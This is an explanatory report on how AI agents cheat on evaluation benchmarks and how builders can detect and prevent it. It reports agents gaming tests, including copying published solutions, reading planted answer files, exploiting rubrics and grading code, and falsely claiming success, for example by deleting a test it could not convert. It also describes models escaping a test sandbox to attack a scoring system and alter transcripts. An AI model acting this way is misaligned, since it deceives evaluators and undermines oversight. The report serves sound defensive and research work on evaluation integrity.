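Answers recalled from training are the hardest copied answers to rule out because the agent doesn't need to open anything to get them. In *Recall, not reasoning*, an audit of coding agents by the security company Endor Labs, recall was the most common form of confirmed cheating. An answer that appears before any work is good evidence of recall, but an agent that remembers the answer and does the work anyway looks the same as an honest one.

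### Sending doubtful cases to people

CAISI found it helpful to start with automatic reviewers that flag too much, such as every internet search, and then narrow their instructions after people checked the results. Some reviewing models mislabeled legitimate puzzle solutions as shortcuts, but they became much more reliable when given the intended solution. CAISI also used several models and treated disagreements between them as a sign that a rule was unclear.

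Human reviewers can rate the strength of the evidence for cheating instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. *ReplicationBench* (2025), in which agents replicate astrophysics papers, uses a four-level scale: blatant cheating, strong suspicion, minor concerns and no evidence. Copying a provided answer verbatim counts as blatant cheating, while one unexplained jump in an otherwise sound run is a minor concern. The middle levels are useful because a high containment score or a missing step is rarely proof of cheating.

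PaperBench, a rubric-graded benchmark for AI agents, lets agents browse the web but forbids them from using the original authors' code or other online replications of the paper. Starace and colleagues searched the logs of 646 runs for forbidden addresses and had people review the matches. They confirmed 10 violations, about 1.5% of runs, and gave each of those runs a score of zero. A search for known addresses can't detect copying from unlisted sites or code that the model remembers from training.

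### The Cybench audit

An audit by the security company Dreadnode found a much higher rate. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models with web search on 23 Cybench puzzles of medium difficulty. Each model attempted every puzzle under three sets of instructions: no rule against cheating, a short rule, and a detailed rule that threatened automatic failure. This produced 1,518 runs, but the team later excluded 23 in which one model had barely acted.

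A language model checked every transcript for web searches aimed at published solutions and for attempts to read answers from the test environment. A program then searched for the same signs, because the model tended to overlook them in transcripts of more than 100 messages. The model reconsidered cases where the two disagreed, and a person resolved any remaining disagreements.

| | No rule | Short rule | Detailed rule |
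|---|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Runs with attempted cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes with signs of cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Runs passed without signs of cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

The audit's main figures come from the 506 of its 1,518 runs that had no rule. The agents passed 210 of these runs, or 41.5%. Of those passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating. Removing them leaves 132 passes, or 26.1% of the 506 runs.

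That 26.1% probably understates what the agents could do, because an agent that looked up a solution might have solved the puzzle without it. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles with no rule, but only 8 without signs of cheating. With the short rule it passed 20, all without such signs. Rerunning the agent with the shortcut closed therefore measures its ability better than subtracting the suspicious passes.

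Kouremetis and colleagues also counted it as cheating when an agent searched for the puzzle or its competition by name, even if the agent found nothing useful. Copying may therefore have contributed little to some of the 78 passes. However, the audit had no category for solutions recalled from training. Each model attempted each puzzle only once per set of instructions, and the team estimates that chance alone could change a model's result by about four puzzles.

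These figures are weak evidence of how often agents copy in rubric-graded benchmarks. Cybench has no rubric. A program checks whether the flag is correct, so a single copied string earns full credit, and many of the puzzles have published walkthroughs. A rubric with many criteria may give less credit for one copied value, but an agent could still earn full credit by copying a published report that meets all of them.

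### Keeping answers out of reach

The Cybench results suggest that a rule in the task text is worth adding, since cheating fell and agents solved at least as many puzzles honestly. Between no rule and the detailed rule, runs with suspicious web searches fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which agents tried to read answers from the environment rose from 15 to 20. Builders can make those attempts useless by removing the answers from the environment.

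*PRBench* (2026), in which agents reproduce physics papers, separates the agent's workspace from the task directory and adds the reference data only after the run ends. CAISI also recommends removing saved project histories and configuration files that reveal solutions. In the invoice task, the builders would delete the colleague's summary and store the rubric on a different machine. These changes would barely reduce the task's realism, unless such summaries are a normal part of the work.

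Limiting network access is a harder choice because agents also need the internet for legitimate work. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline, but it lets agents in its cybersecurity evaluations install software and visit approved sites because it had seen agents use the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation. *CTFusion* (2026) points out that human competitors usually begin a puzzle with a web search, so an agent that can't search faces a less realistic task. Appen's *When an Agent Passes the Test but Misses the Point* argues that no one can remove every public solution and still leave the network access that realistic work needs.

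Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. OpenAI first said the models had reached the answer key, but an independent investigation concluded that the attack targeted the scoring system. Angulo and colleagues note that this was a single incident with relaxed safety settings, so it can't be used to estimate how common such escapes are. The transcripts had been altered, which is a good reason to keep network logs where the agent can't reach them.

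Builders can also keep tasks private. Starace and colleagues published 20 PaperBench papers and kept a separate set for internal use. However, outsiders can't inspect private tasks for errors or check how agents solved them. When users discovered that agents could read fixes in SWE-bench's project histories, they could use public logs to estimate how much this had affected the leaderboard. As a compromise, CAISI suggests that evaluators publish transcripts for a representative sample of tasks and hold back the rest.

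Angulo and colleagues distinguish five ways a model can get information about an answer, and keeping the test set private prevents only one of them, the appearance of test items in training data. If the builders based the invoice task on a published court case, a model could know the outcome without having seen the task. A model could also have learned from later news about the events, or have practised on many tasks with the same pattern. Fifth, a model could find the answer during the run, and whether it can do so depends on how each evaluator sets up the agent.

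For that reason, Angulo and colleagues want each published score to come with a statement of which of the five the evaluator controlled, with "unknown" allowed as an entry. Few evaluators report this now. Of 21 documents about systems that could have looked up answers during a run, only one fully described its safeguards. That count is approximate because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed on this question.

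## Testing the grader with submissions that should fail

Checks for copying start only after an agent has finished a run. Builders can find many grading faults earlier by running the grader on a few control submissions, which they write themselves and whose correct grades they already know. If an empty report earns points, the grader is faulty, and nobody has to decide whether an agent cheated.

Six controls cover the main shortcuts and the opposite mistake of failing good work:

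| Control submission | Expected result | Likely fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No points | The grader gives credit by default |
| Task text restated | No points | Criteria leak, and restating them is enough |
| Confident claims with no files | No points | Criteria reward assertions |
| Right answer by a wrong method | No credit for the faulty part | Criteria check only the final value |
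| Reference answer | Full marks | A criterion or an expected value is wrong |
| Valid alternative | Full marks | The rubric is too rigid |

Many benchmark builders already test their graders with an empty submission and the reference answer. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, requires every reference solution to score 1.000 and an agent that does nothing to score 0.000. Li, Jin and colleagues admit a task to their automatically built benchmarks only if its reference solution scores at least 0.9 when run in the real environment with the real grader.

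A grader can pass both of these tests and still fail to distinguish invented data from correct data. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes three prepared submissions to a published grader for a data-collection task. One had an empty data file with tidy supporting records, one had 2,345 invented rows in the correct format, and one had exactly the right data. The invented and correct data received the same total and the same marks on all six dimensions, and could be told apart only by comparing them with the true records.

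The confident report imitates how agents sometimes behave. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't convert.

A control also has to fail for the right reason. If the builders save the confident report under the wrong file name, the grader may give it zero because the file is missing, and the builders learn nothing about the criteria. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) guards against this by requiring each bad submission to fail on exactly the check it targets. One of its controls, for example, relies on information that a later update replaced.

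*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) adds tests of the grader's behaviour. Grading the same result twice must give the same verdict, grading must not change the files or records under review, and the grader must accept a permitted alternative spelling of a required output. A language-model judge's verdict can vary between runs, so builders should grade each control several times.

### Running the agent without its files

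Benchmark builders won't think of every unsupported report that could score well, but they can have an agent write some. They give the agent the task text without the task's files, then grade its report to see how many points it earns by guessing.

The idea of testing a grader with submissions that should fail comes from partial-input baselines in earlier language research. One standard test gives a model two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first. Researchers found that models could often answer correctly after seeing only the second sentence, because its wording gave away the answer. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Bowman and Dahl's 2021 argument that such giveaways make language benchmarks overestimate what models can do.

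Builders can also hide one input at a time. On the invoice task, an agent that has the invoices but not the contract can still find the duplicate, name the earlier bill and recommend a dispute, which earns 5 points under the repaired rubric. It shouldn't be able to give the correct total or the excess over the price cap. If it can, the cap probably appears elsewhere in the folder.

A careful agent may report that the files are missing and score zero. That doesn't show what a less careful agent could score, so the builders should also ask the careful agent to write the most plausible report it can without the files.

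### The invoice rubric before and after repair

Suppose the builders grade all six controls with the original invoice rubric and the repaired one, using a judge that applies the criteria as written:

- The restatement repeats the most explicit version of the task text.
- The confident report says that every price was checked against the cap and that duplicates were looked for. It recommends a dispute and refers to a spreadsheet that doesn't exist.
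- The wrong-method report misses a $220 overcharge on one invoice and invents one of the same size on another, so its total is still $4,180.
- The reference answer has all the right findings and describes both checks.
- The valid alternative has the same findings in a table. It doesn't describe the checks, and it recommends asking the supplier for a credit note.

| Control submission | Original rubric | Repaired rubric | After two more changes |
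|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task text restated | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident claims with no files | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct total from two errors | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Reference answer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Valid alternative | 5 | 8 | 10 |

The original rubric gives the same score to both a complete audit in table form and a report written without doing any of the work. The revised rubric no longer gives credit for unsupported claims, but the controls show that two faults remain.

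The wrong-method report still gets full marks, because its two errors cancel out in the total and the repaired rubric accepts five correct excess amounts out of six. The builders can fix this by giving the 3 points for the total only if every listed amount is correct, which a program can check. The report then scores 7, the same as the honest report that missed $220. The builders may still want to penalize the invented overcharge.

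The valid alternative loses 2 points because a request for a credit note isn't literally a dispute. The builders can tell the judge to accept any advice to recover or withhold the money.

The controls can also show how much a judge error would change the score. If the confident report adds that "several invoices appear twice" and the judge accepts this as naming invoice 1147, that one error adds 4 points, 2 for the duplicate and 2 for the recommendation, which now has a finding to support it. Near misses like this one, based on the three types of judge error that Mahmoud and colleagues found, make good additional controls. The attempts that RubricCraft compares can supply further valid alternatives.

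### Letting a model attack the rubric

Someone who writes both a rubric and the bad submissions used to test it may overlook the same gap in both. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to write the bad submissions. Its tests use single written answers, not agent runs.

Each of their 169 main tasks has a question that demands a firm conclusion and a small set of documents that can't support one. An honest answer has to say so. For each task, a certificate lists what an honest answer must say and which claims it must not make. The test has four steps:

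1. **Write the rubric.** A model sees the question and the documents, but not the certificate. Its instructions don't hint that the question has no answer.
2. **Attack it.** Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, whether or not it is honest.
3. **Judge both answers.** Claude Haiku 4.5 applies the rubric to the attack and to a prepared honest answer, without knowing which is which.
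4. **Verify the attack.** Claude Opus 5 checks the attacking answer against the certificate.

The team counts a rubric as exploited if the attack scores at least as high as the honest answer and the verifier finds that the attack violates the certificate.

One task requires the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents report no trials on preventing infection and give no such probability. The generated rubric still gives full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved that the drug has no effect. The attacker wrote 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

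Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from 11 models on 150 tasks. The share of rubrics that attacks exploited ranged from 8% for Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. The team broke down results by task type for three Claude models. Most of these models' failures came from tasks with too little evidence, where 52–60% of attacks succeeded, and none came from questions with a false premise.

The team also ran a harder test on 45 tasks, chosen because at least two of three reference models had already written exploitable rubrics for them. The 11 models' rubrics were exploited in 36% to 98% of cases. A generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers was exploited in 64% of cases, less often than the rubrics from seven of the models. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from detailed criteria which false claim to make.

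When the team turned each certificate into a rubric, the attacker exploited none of the 45. That result doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no exploits is (1 − *p*)⁴⁵. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

> *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/45) = 0.064

At 95% confidence, 0 out of 45 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6.4%. The result was also partly predetermined, because the same certificate supplied both the criteria and the verifier's rules. It shows that the attack fails when the rubric already penalises the forbidden claims, but a rubric writer still has to identify those claims.

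The rates also depend heavily on the verifier. The team took 45 rubrics by Opus 5, with attacks by GPT-5.5 and the judge's scores, and changed only the model that checked the attacks:

| Verifier | Rubrics counted as exploited | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 45 | 75.6% |

The other two verifiers flagged all 15 attacks that Opus flagged, and many more. Opus may have missed violations, or the others may have been too strict. In an earlier check, one of the benchmark's authors agreed with Opus on 38 of 40 answers, but that sample was small and contained different answers. All three verifiers relied on the same certificates, so agreement between them wouldn't prove a violation. The team audited the prepared honest answers and found that some left out things their certificates required.

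This uncertainty also affects the 0 out of 45 result in the certificate test. Opus flagged 15 of the 34 attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol flagged, or 44%. If Opus also caught only 44% of violations in the certificate test, the true violation rate could be as high as about 15% (0.064 ÷ 0.44).

The 8–26% range is also a poor estimate for ordinary use, because the attacker had read the rubric and was trying to beat it. In a smaller test without an attacker, a model that hadn't seen the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 questions. On the 13 questions with at least one honest answer, no dishonest answer received the rubric's top score. An agent taking a benchmark is usually in a similar position to that model, unless it has trained against the rubric or found it during the run.

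Builders who try this on an agent benchmark need to hide the expected values from the attacker. Otherwise, on the invoice task, the attacker would copy $4,180 and both invoice numbers from the rubric, and a passing grade would show only that the rubric has to stay secret.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses attacks to repair rubrics for single answers. An attacker looks for an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, which a separate judge must confirm. One such answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. Another model then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact.

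The team tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. These rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in a single step. Removing the instruction to attack from the loop lowered accuracy to 72.8%. However, the loop does not ensure that a good answer keeps its marks, so builders who use it should grade the reference answer and the valid alternative again after every repair.

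### Attacking the whole benchmark

An agent can also gain points by interfering with the grading software instead of writing a persuasive report. Wang, Li and colleagues built BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent reads a benchmark's code, lists its flaws and then tries to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks. BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten well-known agent benchmarks and got nearly perfect scores on nine of them.

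These scores show what the graders would accept, not how often agents cheat. BenchJack had access to the grading code, which an agent being tested may never see. Most of the ten benchmarks relied on tests and scripts, so the audit covers the software around a rubric better than the rubric itself.

The team then had another coding agent fix the flaws and ran BenchJack again. The first round of fixes stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After up to three rounds, it fell from near 100% to under 10% on these four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The others had deeper problems that small code fixes couldn't solve, such as running the agent and the grader in the same environment.

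Builders should look for a new attack after each repair, including repairs to rubrics, because a control submission that now fails shows only that one shortcut no longer works. Wang, Li and colleagues also recommend running an agent that gives empty responses on every task, since a fault may affect only one task. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) combines several of these methods. Scripted cheats must score zero, repeated runs must agree, and the builders test what the agent can reach and compare real runs with their records.

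### Scanning transcripts for missed flaws

Real runs can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to put in a control. Reading every transcript takes too long, so *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to scan them for four problems: access to the answer, broken tools, answers that are easy to guess, and unclear answer formats. People then checked a sample of the results.

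In one task from CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research, the agent had to run three scripts and read two labels from the final plot. It found the labels in the plotting code and never ran the scripts. Its answer was correct, so a grader that checks only the labels can't detect that the agent skipped the required steps.

The scanners missed many cases of answer access and raised many false alarms:

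| Scanner | Cases found | Clean transcripts correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% |
| Flagged by either | 75% | 80% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts have this problem. A scanner with GPT-5.4's rates would find 70 of them and wrongly flag 144 of the other 900, so about two thirds of its flags would be wrong. Mohl and colleagues conclude that people need to check what the scanners flag. Some false alarms came from a lack of context. For example, the scanners flagged nearly every run in CVE-Bench because its tasks require agents to break into systems.

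A scan that finds nothing can still be useful if it covers enough transcripts. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 120 clean transcripts rule out a problem rate of 5% or more, even if the scanner catches only half of the cases. As with the 45 rubrics, the calculation starts from the chance of a correct flag. At a 5% problem rate, that chance is 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% per transcript, so the chance of seeing no flags falls to 5% after about 118 transcripts. The result applies only to the agent that produced the transcripts, because another agent might find a shortcut that this one ignored. A scan also can't detect a fault in the grading code that leaves no trace in the transcript.

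### Is it enough to tell agents not to cheat?

Adding a rule to the task text takes far less work than any of these tests. It helped in Dreadnode's Cybench audit, but in other experiments its effect depended on the wording and the agent.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tests seven agents on three kinds of machine-learning task, each with a planted shortcut. In one, each row of a table belongs to a user or device that appears in both the training data and the public test data. An agent can raise its public score by looking up earlier results for that user or device instead of learning to predict new ones, but this doesn't work on a hidden test with new users or devices.

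The agents took a shortcut in 57.1% of runs. The rate was 60.2% when the instructions only told them to optimise the score, and 54.0% when a rule warned them against such shortcuts. GPT-5.4 accounted for much of the difference, as its rate fell by 24.4 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points with the rule, though that increase may be due to chance. Asking the agents to assess each experiment's validity as they went didn't help either.

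The 60.2% figure is disputable, because an agent told only to raise a score could reasonably use any pattern in the data. The 54.0% figure is stronger evidence that a rule isn't enough. However, the models were from early 2026, and the tasks had no rubrics.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, found that more specific rules work much better. They added a folder called "admin" to 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, with the solution and the grading tests inside, and a program recorded every attempt to open them. Five agents did each task under five sets of instructions:

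| Agent | No rule | Warning of a "hacking vulnerability" | Warning of an information leak | Ban on solution and test files | Ban on reading the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

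The first column doesn't necessarily show dishonesty, because a note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid agents from reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The rates are minimums because the program watched only the planted files.

Roth and colleagues consider the vaguest warning the most realistic, since builders can't name a flaw they don't know about. But builders can ban solution and test files without knowing whether any have leaked, and that rule brought every agent down to 7% or less. Even a specific ban can leave a loophole. In one run under the ban on reading the folder, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it could still run the scripts inside.

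Some agents break explicit rules anyway. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports how often models tried to cheat in AISI's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model. AISI counts any shortcut that breaks a task's rules or goes beyond its scope as cheating. GPT-5.4 tried one in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%.

Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports rates for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates for other models, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

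Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than shortcuts to a higher score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was still using. Gray Swan's cheating rates therefore don't predict how often these models would exploit a rubric. But they suggest that an open shortcut could distort a leaderboard, because it would help some agents far more than others.

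Builders should also keep their bad control submissions where agents can't find them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. An agent that opens a folder of failed controls could copy them too.
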